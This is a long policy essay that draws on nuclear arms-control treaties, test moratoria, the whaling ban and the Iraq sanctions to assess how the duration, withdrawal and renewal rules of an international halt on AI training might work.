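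However, inspections stopped when the treaty expired, and New START didn't take effect until 14 months later. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was still in force during the gap, but its limit on warheads didn't apply until the end of 2012 and it had no inspections. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the range of intelligence estimates widens without inspections, and that commanders then tend to ask for more weapons.

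| | SALT I (expired 1977) | START I (expired 2009) | New START (expired 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on a successor at expiry | under way | nearly finished | none |
| Successor | signed in 1979, never ratified | signed after 4 months, in force after 14 | none by December 2026 |
| Promise to keep the old limits | by both sides | only a general promise of cooperation | by Russia, if the United States does the same |
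| Inspections | never part of the agreement | stopped at expiry | stopped in 2020 |

There is no evidence that either side quickly exceeded the limits after any of these expiries. In 1977 and 2009 a successor treaty was being negotiated, and breaking the limits would have put it at risk. Neither side has had that reason for restraint in 2026, yet the limits still seem to have held for ten months, which suggests that they can hold without talks, at least for a short time. Three cases are too few, though, to separate the effect of talks from other factors.

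The expiry of START I in 2009 also carried little risk because both countries deployed far fewer warheads than the 6,000 it allowed, although the treaty's counting rules put the American total just under that limit. Letting a cap lapse does little harm when nobody plans to exceed it. The same would be true of an AI cap only if it were set above anything companies wanted to train, and members would then hardly need it.

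### Treaties that either side could leave

The ABM Treaty of 1972 strictly limited defences against long-range missiles, and it had no end date. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, because he wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia objected but could not stop him. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on missiles with several warheads. Congress didn't vote on the withdrawal. Thirty-two members of the House sued Bush, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

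The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, again with no end date. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Just over two weeks later, the United States tested a land-based missile that the treaty would have banned. The American military had clearly used the notice period to prepare, and AI companies would probably do the same if their government gave notice of leaving a halt.

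Either party to a two-party treaty can end it, whether or not the treaty has an end date. An expiring treaty ends if one party does nothing, while a standing treaty ends only if one party gives notice, states its reasons and waits. The difference matters most when a government is undecided or busy with other things. New START's limits lost their legal force in 2026 although neither government had given notice to end them. If the treaty had stood until one side withdrew, the same inaction would have kept it in force.

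A determined government can leave a treaty with or without an end date, and Trump might have left New START even if it had been permanent. He had already taken the United States out of the INF Treaty and, in 2020, out of the Open Skies Treaty, under which more than 30 countries allowed unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. But he would have had to leave openly and explain the decision, and allies and Congress would have had several months to object.

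How often members use such an exit gives a rough idea of how long a standing halt might last. The ABM and INF treaties had two members each and together lasted about 61 years. That is about 122 member-years and two withdrawals, or 1.6 percent a year for each member. If the United States and China were the only members of an AI halt and each left at that rate, the chance that both would still be in it after 20 years would be about 52 percent. With 15 members leaving at the same rate, the chance that none had left after 20 years would be below 1 percent.

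Those figures are probably too pessimistic, because they come only from treaties that ended. No party has left the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, though any can do so on a year's notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had around 190 members for decades, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But the ABM and INF treaties covered weapons that one of two rivals badly wanted to build, and an AI halt may have more in common with them than with a treaty on space.

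Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* explains that when one party leaves a treaty between two countries, the treaty ends for both, but a treaty among many countries usually continues for the rest. Open Skies continued without the United States, although Russia left about a year later. If the United States left an AI halt of 15 members, the other 14 would still have to obey it while American companies trained larger models, and few of them would accept that for long. Drafters can plan for this. Helfer cites a convention on women's political rights that ends if fewer than six parties remain. An AI halt could instead name the members whose departure ends it, or let the others suspend their obligations while they decide what to do.

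### Who judges the reason for leaving

The ABM Treaty's wording on "supreme interests" comes from a standard withdrawal clause that first appeared in the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, with a notice period of three months. Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* traces how the clause became usual in arms control. Governments include it because they cannot foresee what may happen.

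The clause applies if a party "decides" that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The party must state what the events are, but no one else has to agree that they are serious enough. Finke's proposal to allow withdrawal from an AI halt only in extraordinary circumstances would therefore do little to restrain members if drafters copied the standard wording. A stricter rule would need someone other than the departing government to judge the circumstances. Governments have rarely given anyone that power over their own weapons, and some would probably refuse to sign a treaty that required it.

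### When the text has no rule on leaving

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the presumption under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention is that parties cannot withdraw. A party that qualifies for an exception must still give at least 12 months' notice, which is longer than most arms control treaties require.

Helfer shows that Article 56 was a compromise between lawyers. In 1957 Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the United Nations commission that drafted the rules, proposed to presume that a treaty without an exit clause lasts until all the parties agree to end it, with exceptions that included alliances and trade treaties. His successor, Sir Humphrey Waldock, preferred to list which kinds of treaty a party could leave, and put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The commission couldn't agree on the list, so the final article refers to the "nature" of the treaty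 without defining it.

A government trying to leave an AI halt that had no exit clause would thus face a serious argument that it had no right to. The government would say that a halt on commercial technology is more like a trade treaty, and the other members would say that it is more like a disarmament treaty. No court could settle the dispute unless the parties had accepted its jurisdiction.

North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, although the covenant has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that nobody could leave it, partly because other human rights treaties of the same period did have exit clauses, which suggested that the omission was deliberate. The UN Secretary-General held that North Korea could leave only if every other party consented. North Korea later resumed sending reports to the committee, but staying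 in a human rights treaty placed little burden on it. Other governments have left treaties that had no exit clause, or left without giving the required year's notice, and a government that saw an AI halt as a threat to its security could probably do the same.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 with a fixed term and now has no end date. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other parties promised not to acquire any. Koremenos uses the treaty as her main example of governments learning from a limited first term. Article X called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods", rather than having it expire unless renewed. The decision needed a majority of all the parties,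 not only of those voting.

Article X.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no rule for a conference that failed to reach a majority. With 178 parties by 1995, any option needed 90 votes. If 85 governments had wanted an indefinite extension, 60 a single further term and 33 a series of terms, no option would have passed, and nobody could have been sure that the treaty was still in force.

Governments had begun arguing about this years earlier. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, the prime minister of India, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995 and called for a replacement. India had never joined the treaty, but Nigeria, which had, also spoke of expiry. Graham, then the top lawyer of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in 1989 that if the conference failed, the treaty would continue indefinitely until a majority of the parties agreed otherwise. On this reading,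 the conference could decide only how long the treaty would last, so it could choose one final term but could not end the treaty immediately.

Graham's case rests mainly on the negotiations of the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy, West Germany and Switzerland objected. An Italian delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that future generations couldn't adjust. The 25-year conference was the compromise. Egypt's delegate accepted the conference on condition that it could not end the treaty after 25 years, and Graham found no government in the talks that argued for automatic expiry.

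Graham worked for a government that wanted the treaty to last, but he probably had the better legal argument. Nothing in the text provides for automatic expiry, and the Egyptian statement is strong evidence of what at least one delegation thought it was accepting. The obvious objection is that the conference was a concession to governments that didn't want a permanent treaty. They gained little if a failed conference made the treaty permanent anyway, because the nuclear powers could get what they wanted by preventing a decision. The legal scholar Georges Fischer thought the ambiguous text allowed a majority to end the treaty after 25 years.

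The dispute affected bargaining power long before anyone voted, and each side preferred the reading that helped it. Many countries without nuclear weapons were angry that the nuclear powers had done so little to disarm. These countries could demand concessions in return for saving the treaty if it would lapse without a majority, but they had much less leverage if it would continue regardless.

In 1967, Italy had proposed that the treaty run for a fixed term, then renew for another term of the same length for every government that hadn't given six months' notice that it was leaving. No conference could have deadlocked, because there would have been nothing to vote on. Graham notes that governments would not have tied themselves to the treaty forever, and no expiry date would have given them a reason to have a bomb ready for the day after. For an AI halt, a similar rule would give every member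 a regular chance to leave without putting the whole agreement at risk. But the members most eager to train would all have the same exit date, and one departure could set off others.

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference met in New York in April 1995, its president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, tried to avoid a vote. Canada had proposed an indefinite extension, and more than 100 governments sponsored the proposal, so it clearly had a majority. But a vote of, say, 110 to 65 would have made the treaty permanent over the open opposition of more than a third of its members, any of which could leave on three months' notice. The delegates also hadn't agreed whether a ballot would be secret.

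Instead, they negotiated a package. Governments that had doubts about a permanent treaty obtained stronger review conferences every five years and a list of disarmament goals, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Arab governments obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. On 11 May the conference adopted the extension without a vote, in a text recording that "a majority exists" for it. Several governments then stated their objections, but none left.

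The countries that agreed in 1995 to drop the Non-Proliferation Treaty's end date got less than they had hoped. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and disagreement over creating one caused the 2015 review conference to fail. The nuclear powers no longer need anyone's vote to keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, so the limits on other countries remain even when a review conference fails. This is a great advantage for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but governments that accepted the limits in return for disarmament lost their best means of insisting on it.

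Countries that are behind in AI could be in the same position. They might accept a halt in exchange for access to the benefits of safe models, or for a promise that the leading countries will share their safety research. Before agreeing to make the halt permanent, they would be wise to get the promised benefits or research, or to include a term that loosens the halt for them if the leaders don't deliver.

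## The 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium and the later test halts

For 34 months, from November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty. Each government had announced its own halt and could end it at any time. The American halt began with an end date, but after it expired, the United States went another 20 months without testing because nobody gave the order to test.

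### An offer for one year

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest test series to that point, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same, according to an American history in the document archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. The United States was about to start its own test series. In a *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), President Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union promised not to test "in bold headlines" and added "in small type" that it might test again if the United States did.

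That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a control system could detect tests. On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The treaty could then extend the halt a year at a time, provided the United States determined at the start of each year that the inspection system was working and that wider arms control was making satisfactory progress. If either condition failed, the halt would expire and the United States would be free to test.

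Khrushchev agreed to open talks on 31 October but did not agree to a moratorium. The last American test took place on 30 October, but Soviet tests continued until 3 November, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). William Ogle was a physicist who helped run American tests from 1945 until the 1980s, and the Energy Department published his history after his death.

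The Soviet Union had broken Eisenhower's condition within days. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of "any obligation", but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union had already finished testing four days earlier. If the condition had worked automatically, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

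### Past the end date

By August 1959 there was no treaty, and the one-year American halt was due to end on 31 October. The negotiators had adjourned until 12 October so that Eisenhower and Khrushchev could meet first, and Time reported that Eisenhower thought the remaining weeks too few for progress. Despite objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the weapons, he extended the halt to 31 December, and Britain followed.

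The Soviet government responded with a pledge that had no end date. The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) reported from Moscow that the government would be free to test "only in the case of resumption" by the Western powers. The two halts now had opposite defaults, because the American one would end on a set date unless Eisenhower extended it again.

*Memorandum of Meeting*, published by the State Department's historical office, records that Vice President Nixon and senior officials met on 11 December to discuss the moratorium's coming expiry. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, wanted to extend the moratorium week by week in private, while saying in public that the United States had no present intention of testing but reserved the right to test. Nixon worried that this might in effect become an indefinite moratorium. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, listed events that could each be a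 reason to wait, including two summits, a presidential visit to the Soviet Union and the American elections. Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's special assistant, asked whether the United States would ever resume testing at all. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that about 80 percent of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted tests right after New Year.

On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the halt would expire two days later. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any test beforehand. Khrushchev renewed the Soviet pledge on 3 January 1960, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of testing.

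| Period | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| November 1958 to August 1959 | halt until 31 October 1959 | no tests, but no promise |
| September to December 1959 | halt until 31 December | no tests unless the West resumes |
| January 1960 to August 1961 | free to test after an announcement | no tests unless the West resumes |

In June 1960, during the last stage of the halt, Eisenhower told McCone that no moratorium existed and asked why the United States shouldn't go ahead with unannounced tests. McCone accepted in *Memorandum for the Files by McCone* that the halt had technically ended but pointed out that no testing had taken place. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had also made a new offer in March, which McCone read as extending the moratorium while they negotiated a limited treaty. He concluded that "for all practical purposes, a moratorium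 does exist by directive of the President."

The halt continued in practice after it expired. The United States was then free to test, but a test still needed a presidential order and a public announcement, and whoever tested first would be blamed for ending the halt. An AI halt probably would not continue after expiring, because companies that already wanted to resume training could do so without a president's order.

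France had made none of these promises. It exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and for a year the Soviet Union did not treat this as a reason to resume testing. In March 1961 the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the Americans and the British of dragging out the talks so that France could finish its tests. After the fourth French test, that April, he warned that more of them might "compel" the Soviet Union to test too. According to notes in the ICAAD archive, the American negotiator Charles Stelle pointed out in Geneva that September that the Soviet Union had resumed testing even though France had paused. The French tests seem to have been more an excuse for the Soviet resumption than its cause.

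### What counted as a test

American officials also disagreed about what the moratorium covered. The military wanted to check that an accident that set off a bomb's chemical explosive would not cause a nuclear explosion. These experiments could release a little nuclear energy. At the December 1959 meeting, Herter had no objection to them, and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the government could describe them as experiments. McCone feared that newspapers would call them weapons tests, which would help Soviet propaganda as much as a real resumption of testing. The Los Alamos laboratory began the experiments early in 1960 and secretly ran about 35 before the moratorium ended. The largest nuclear yield was equivalent to less than half a pound of TNT.

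In August 1960 Eisenhower was inclined to authorise small secret explosions if he could keep them from the press, because the talks had taken so long and nobody could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't testing. The *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, urged him to drop the idea because "this government cannot keep a secret". McCone had already concluded that one or two secret tests in Nevada were possible, but that a useful series would probably become known.

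American newspapers in effect helped the Soviet Union check for secret American tests, while the United States had no similar help. In 1959 the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, said there was "no evidence whatsoever" of secret Soviet tests. In August 1961 a panel of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy the same, but added that secret tests had been feasible, so the question remained unsettled after two years of looking. Members of an AI halt could face the same imbalance if only some of them had a free press.

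### How ready each side was

After October 1958 the United States dismantled most of what it needed for testing in Nevada and the Pacific. According to notes in the ICAAD archive, it budgeted nothing for test readiness in Nevada between June 1960 and early 1961. In January 1961 officials set a goal of being able to fire the six or so most important shots within three to six months, with a warning not to give the impression that tests were imminent. That June, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, told his colleagues that it would be extremely difficult to prepare a test before August.

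The Soviet Union kept its sites more ready for testing. An American intelligence estimate of 7 September 1961, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, judged that preparations there had been under way "for many months" in case leaders decided to test, and that the decision came "probably in late July". *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts that Khrushchev had in fact called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin on 10 July and told them that tests would resume that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, who led the design work on the largest bomb, objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to politicians. At the end of July, when the scientists had been preparing for about three weeks, Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that he had so far held off the decision despite pressure from them.

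Kennedy was also under pressure to resume testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted tests since February, and a July poll found that Americans favoured resuming, even unilaterally, by more than two to one. But the Panofsky panel saw no urgent technical need. Kennedy asked its members whether they would resume underground tests if the Soviet Union was not cheating and would respond by testing in the atmosphere. Panofsky and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said no, but John Foster, who wanted to develop the neutron bomb, said yes. Kennedy decided to wait.

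The Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, that it would resume testing. The Americans had learned of this through intelligence only shortly beforehand, in time to start drafting a reply, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's records. The first explosion came 49 hours after the broadcast, Time reported, and Ogle counts 45 explosions in 65 days. On 30 October a bomber dropped the largest bomb ever exploded, over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Its yield was 50 megatons, more than 3,300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Wellerstein, who draws on later Russian accounts (Ogle's history gives 63 megatons). Scientists had designed and built it in under four months, around a casing left over from a project abandoned in the 1950s. Sakharov had its yield halved to reduce the fallout.

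Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Staff in Nevada had been preparing since 1 September and fired the first shot on the 15th. This took two weeks rather than three to six months because they used small underground devices, which Kennedy's advisers had worried would look feeble beside the Soviet ones. Atmospheric tests did not resume until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

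### Why the moratorium failed

The lack of a treaty probably contributed to the end of the moratorium, as some argue, but it can't explain why the halt ended in the summer of 1961, because the talks had been stuck for long stretches since 1959. The moratorium was meant to cover the negotiation, which had stalled by 1961. The West cut its demand from 20 inspections a year on each country's territory to 12, while the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union also wanted three administrators, one from each bloc and one neutral, to run the control organisation, with a veto over what it did. Bradbury suspected that the Soviet Union no longer thought a test ban worth the trouble.

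Others blame the end of the moratorium on the lack of verification, which did a lot to turn Americans against the halt. Underground shots in the autumn of 1958 had shown that the system agreed in Geneva would detect less than the experts had thought, and a tester could muffle an explosion further by setting it off in a large cavity. But the Soviet Union ended the halt, and it seems to have had little fear of American cheating. Inspectors might still have helped by noticing work at the Soviet sites months earlier.

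The Berlin crisis best explains the timing. Khrushchev had threatened to end Western rights in the city. According to the American estimate, he had tried an air show, a halt to troop cuts and a bigger defence budget, and none had moved the West. Testing was a stronger threat. It also met a military demand, especially for research on missile defence, that had grown with every month of the halt. Khrushchev later said that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume. A moratorium that stops weapons work lets this kind of demand build up, and a crisis then determines when governments act on it.

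The effect of lacking a legal commitment is harder to judge. Khrushchev broke a public promise with two days' notice, and the main consequence was bad publicity at a time when he wanted to frighten people. Breaking a ratified treaty would have had worse consequences for him, but he was prepared to risk a war over Berlin, so a treaty might not have stopped him.

### Would a better rule have saved it?

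A formal renewal rule would probably have ended the moratorium sooner. Under Eisenhower's 1958 conditions, the president would have had to confirm each year that an agreed inspection system was installed and working. McCone thought installation would take several years, so the halt would have failed its first renewal. If the decision had belonged to Congress, the committee McCone described would have voted to test in January 1960. The moratorium lasted because nobody had to approve its continuation once its end date had passed.

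A standing treaty with a notice period might have worked better than the moratorium. If the Soviet Union had given three months' notice at the Kremlin meeting, as the treaty that followed would have required, its first test could not have taken place until 10 October, instead of 1 September. Kennedy would have had those extra weeks to bargain, prepare and rally other governments. Eisenhower had promised advance notice but Khrushchev had not, so the Soviet Union was free to resume testing without warning.

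A notice period can't stop a government determined to test, and Khrushchev might have ignored one or prepared in secret before giving notice. Still, it would have removed some of the reward for surprise, which was large in 1961. Kennedy drew the lesson that if the Soviets "fooled us once", the fault was theirs, but a second time it would be America's own.

### What the 1963 treaty took from it

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, but the Soviet Union refused. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed it again in early September 1961, between Soviet nuclear tests. By 1963 both sides had finished large series of tests and had been through the Cuban missile crisis.

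The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, which had caused the dispute. A government could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other country's borders. Burr and Montford (2003), in their collection of declassified documents on the treaty, write that the pressures for testing that ended the moratorium also shaped the treaty. Testing continued underground, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after 1963.

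The treaty has no end date, so by default the ban continues unless a government openly gives notice and leaves. To reassure the military, the United States made a domestic commitment to stay ready to test in the banned environments. Ogle's history began as background reading for the people who might one day have to carry out those tests.

The ban blocked some projects for good. Wellerstein shows that the American military formally asked for a very large bomb of its own in March 1963, and that the treaty in effect ruled out developing such weapons. For an AI halt, the precedent suggests first covering what members can detect for themselves, such as very large data centres. Developers would then shift their effort to whatever the halt left out, as the weapons laboratories did.

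### The American halt since 1992

The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and declared a one-year moratorium a year later. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment as part of a spending law. President George H. W. Bush disliked the amendment but signed the law that October, a few days after the last known American nuclear explosion.

The amendment had a different default at each stage. Until 1 July 1993 it banned all tests. From then until the end of September 1996 it allowed up to 15, mainly to make weapons safer, but only after the president had sent Congress a report on the plans and 90 days had passed without Congress voting to disapprove. Tests therefore stayed banned if the president did nothing, but once the president had sent a report, they could go ahead if Congress did nothing. After 30 September 1996 the amendment banned tests with no end date, "unless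 a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", which would lift the ban automatically.

President Clinton never used the 15 tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt to September 1994 as long as no other country tested first. China tested that October. Clinton told the Energy Department to prepare for testing, but he continued the halt anyway, as Eisenhower had done in November 1958. In 1994 he extended it by another year, and in 1995 he extended it until a full test ban treaty came into force.

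That treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in September 1996. *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson, 2006) shows from declassified intelligence that China hurried to finish its tests beforehand. France had carried out its last series a few months earlier. Governments had also hurried to test before the 1958 halt, which suggests that a halt with a known starting date will bring a rush before it.

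The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would last indefinitely, but it has never come into force. All 44 countries it lists as having nuclear technology must ratify it first, so any one of them can block it. Nine are holding it up. Among them, the United States and China signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, when it got 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 against.

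By then the American statutory ban had ended too, on a plain reading of the amendment, because India and then Pakistan had tested in May 1998. India was not the rival that most supporters of testing had in mind. Drafters of an AI halt who copy the clause should name the countries whose actions would end it, or a single training run in a minor state could release everyone from the halt.

For more than 25 years, the American halt has rested on neither a statute nor a treaty in force. It has lasted about twelve times as long as the first moratorium. One reason is that the United States had already tested about as often as all other countries together, while China had tested only 45 times, so a general return to testing would help China more. The weapons laboratories also found substitutes for testing in supercomputers and in experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. In 1961 they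 had few such substitutes and a long list of new designs to try. The laboratories' directors now report every year on whether a test is needed, and no report has led to one.

Detection has improved too. The treaty is not in force, but its organisation runs a network of some 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests. Doubts remain about detecting very small explosions. Richelson's documents include an expert panel's findings on a suspected Russian test in 1997 that turned out to be an earthquake.

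The default probably also mattered. If the halt had needed a renewal vote in the Senate in 1999, it might have ended, though some senators who rejected a permanent treaty would have accepted a few more years without tests. Instead, every president since 1993 has been able to keep the halt by doing nothing. Ending it would take an order, money and much visible work. The Energy Department has estimated that even a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare, and a fully instrumented one two to three years.

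### The dispute since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, runs nuclear tests, and Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo without exploding any warhead. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

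American officials argue that Russia and China already carry out very small tests that release some nuclear energy. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020. China denied it, and the treaty's organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The dispute resembles the one in 1959 over whether experiments too small for outsiders to identify count as tests. If "equal basis" means tests of that size, the United States could resume testing without any explosion that other countries could confirm.

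The halt on larger explosions seems to have held through 2026. Congress could pass a law forbidding tests or refusing to fund them, but Trump could veto it. Since 2023, Putin has said that Russia will not test first but will test if the United States does. The Soviet government said the same in August 1959 and kept to it for two years.

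## Bans and sanctions that stay until a vote lifts them

A president can end the American halt on nuclear tests by giving an order. A standing ban that many governments adopted together is harder to end, and a minority of them can keep it in place for decades. Governments that dislike such a ban usually look for a way around it.

### The whaling ban of 1982

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments, sets catch limits for whales under a 1946 convention. Changing a limit requires three-quarters of the votes cast, while most other decisions require a simple majority. In 1982 the Commission voted 25–7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. That was one vote more than the ban needed.

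The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets catch limits at zero for the first seasons "and thereafter", which makes this a standing ban. It also requires the Commission, "by 1990 at the latest", to assess how the ban has affected whale stocks and consider other limits. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains that members had struggled to agree on limits, partly because the scientific data were too uncertain. The clause's wording implied that they might allow some catches once knowledge improved, but it obliges the Commission only to assess and consider. If a new limit falls short of three-quarters of the votes, the limit of zero stays.

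Knowledge did improve, and the Commission's scientists developed a procedure that calculates a safe catch from past catches and surveys of whale numbers. It allows no catch from a stock below 54 percent of its original size. They tested it by simulating a century of whaling in which many of their assumptions were wrong. In 1993 the Commission declined to adopt the procedure, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned. In 1994 members accepted it in principle but would not use it until they had agreed on an inspection system. Talks on inspection stalled in 2006, and the catch limits are still zero.

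Meanwhile, the majority changed sides. In 2006 members voted 33–32 for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, and in September 2018, at a meeting in Brazil, they voted 40–27, with four abstentions, for one that affirmed it. Both declarations needed only a simple majority, and neither could change a catch limit.

At the same meeting, Japan asked for a committee on sustainable whaling and a process for setting catch limits for what it called abundant stocks, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Rejects Japan's Commercial Whaling Bid* (2018). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that opposes whaling, reports 27 votes in favour, 41 against and two abstentions. Japan needed 51 of the 68 votes cast.

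The ban's supporters couldn't have reached 51 votes either. If renewing the ban that day had required a three-quarters vote, it would have lapsed, although 60 percent of those voting supported it. With 68 votes cast, the default decides the result whenever the ban has between 18 and 50 supporters. The same threshold has stopped the Commission from creating a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks, calls a "perennial effort".

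The Commission lets any government join, which weakens the protection that a high threshold gives. Membership grew from 14 in 1972 to 89 by 2018, with 37 members taking part in the 1982 vote. Many of the newcomers had no whaling industry, and each side accused the other of recruiting them for their votes. If an AI council admits new members freely, governments that can't win a vote may recruit others to vote with them. Drafters could require new members to wait a few years before voting on the halt.

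### What the whaling countries did instead

The whaling convention lets a government exempt itself from a new limit by objecting to it within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so, according to the notes in the International Whaling Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019). Norway still relies on its objection. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and now takes several hundred minke whales in most years.

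Japan gave up its objection under pressure from the United States, which threatened to cut Japanese fishing in American waters. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S*, a law article, traces the dispute back to the first American calls for a moratorium. Japan agreed in 1984 to stop commercial whaling and finished withdrawing its objection in 1988. By then the United States was reserving the fish for its own fleet, so Japan lost access to the waters anyway.

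Japan then used another clause, which lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research and requires them to process the carcasses. Its Antarctic research hunt began in the 1987–88 season, right after its commercial hunt there ended, and the meat went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled 12 to 4 that the permits for the Antarctic hunt were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan killed no whales there the following season, then resumed hunting under a new programme, killing 333 a year.

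Iceland had not objected to the whaling ban in 1982, so it was bound by it. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation exempting it from the ban. Members accepted the reservation by a single vote. Iceland had promised in it not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, and it resumed that October.

After the defeat in Brazil, Japan gave notice that it would leave. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its boats set out to hunt commercially the next day. But Japan also stopped whaling in the Antarctic, where research had been its legal reason for hunting, and kept to its own waters, where it set a quota of 227 whales for the rest of the year. Its research programmes had been taking about 600 a year, so leaving reduced the number of whales it killed. The Japanese eat only a few thousand tonnes of whale meat a year, compared with more than 200,000 tonnes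 in the early 1960s.

Despite these exits, the ban sharply reduced catches. Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year around 1980, but since the late 1980s commercial and research hunts together have not taken much more than 2,000 in any year. Humpback whales off the eastern coast of South America have recovered from a few hundred in the 1950s to about 25,000. The ban explains only part of this recovery, because the Commission had already protected humpback and blue whales in the 1960s. It mattered more for species that whalers were still hunting in 1982, such as minke, Bryde's and sperm whales.

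The Commission has also tried the opposite default. It lets indigenous communities in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere hunt whales for food, and for years it set their catch limits for a fixed term, after which the limits fell to zero unless members renewed them. In 2002, after members refused Japan a coastal hunt, Japan and its allies blocked the renewal for Arctic bowhead whales by one vote. A special meeting restored the limit five months later. In 2018 members changed the rule by a three-quarters vote. From 2026 the limits renew automatically every six years if the Commission's scientists find no harm to the stock and the hunt stays as it was. Few members opposed these hunts, so requiring repeated votes had done little except give Japan something to bargain with.

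### Iraq and the reverse veto

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with it. The ban exempted medicine and food, but Iraq paid for its imports with oil, which it could no longer sell. After the 1991 war, the Council made lifting the sanctions depend on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes (Keeley, 2000, *The Sanctions on Iraq*). None of the resolutions set an end date.

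A Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. That rule made sanctions on Iraq hard to impose in 1990 and then hard to lift, because any of the five could block a vote to end them. David Caron, an American legal scholar, called this a reverse veto in 1993. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, pointed out that the conditions for lifting were also unclear. Each permanent member could decide for itself what Iraq had to do, and the sanctions would stay until all five were satisfied.

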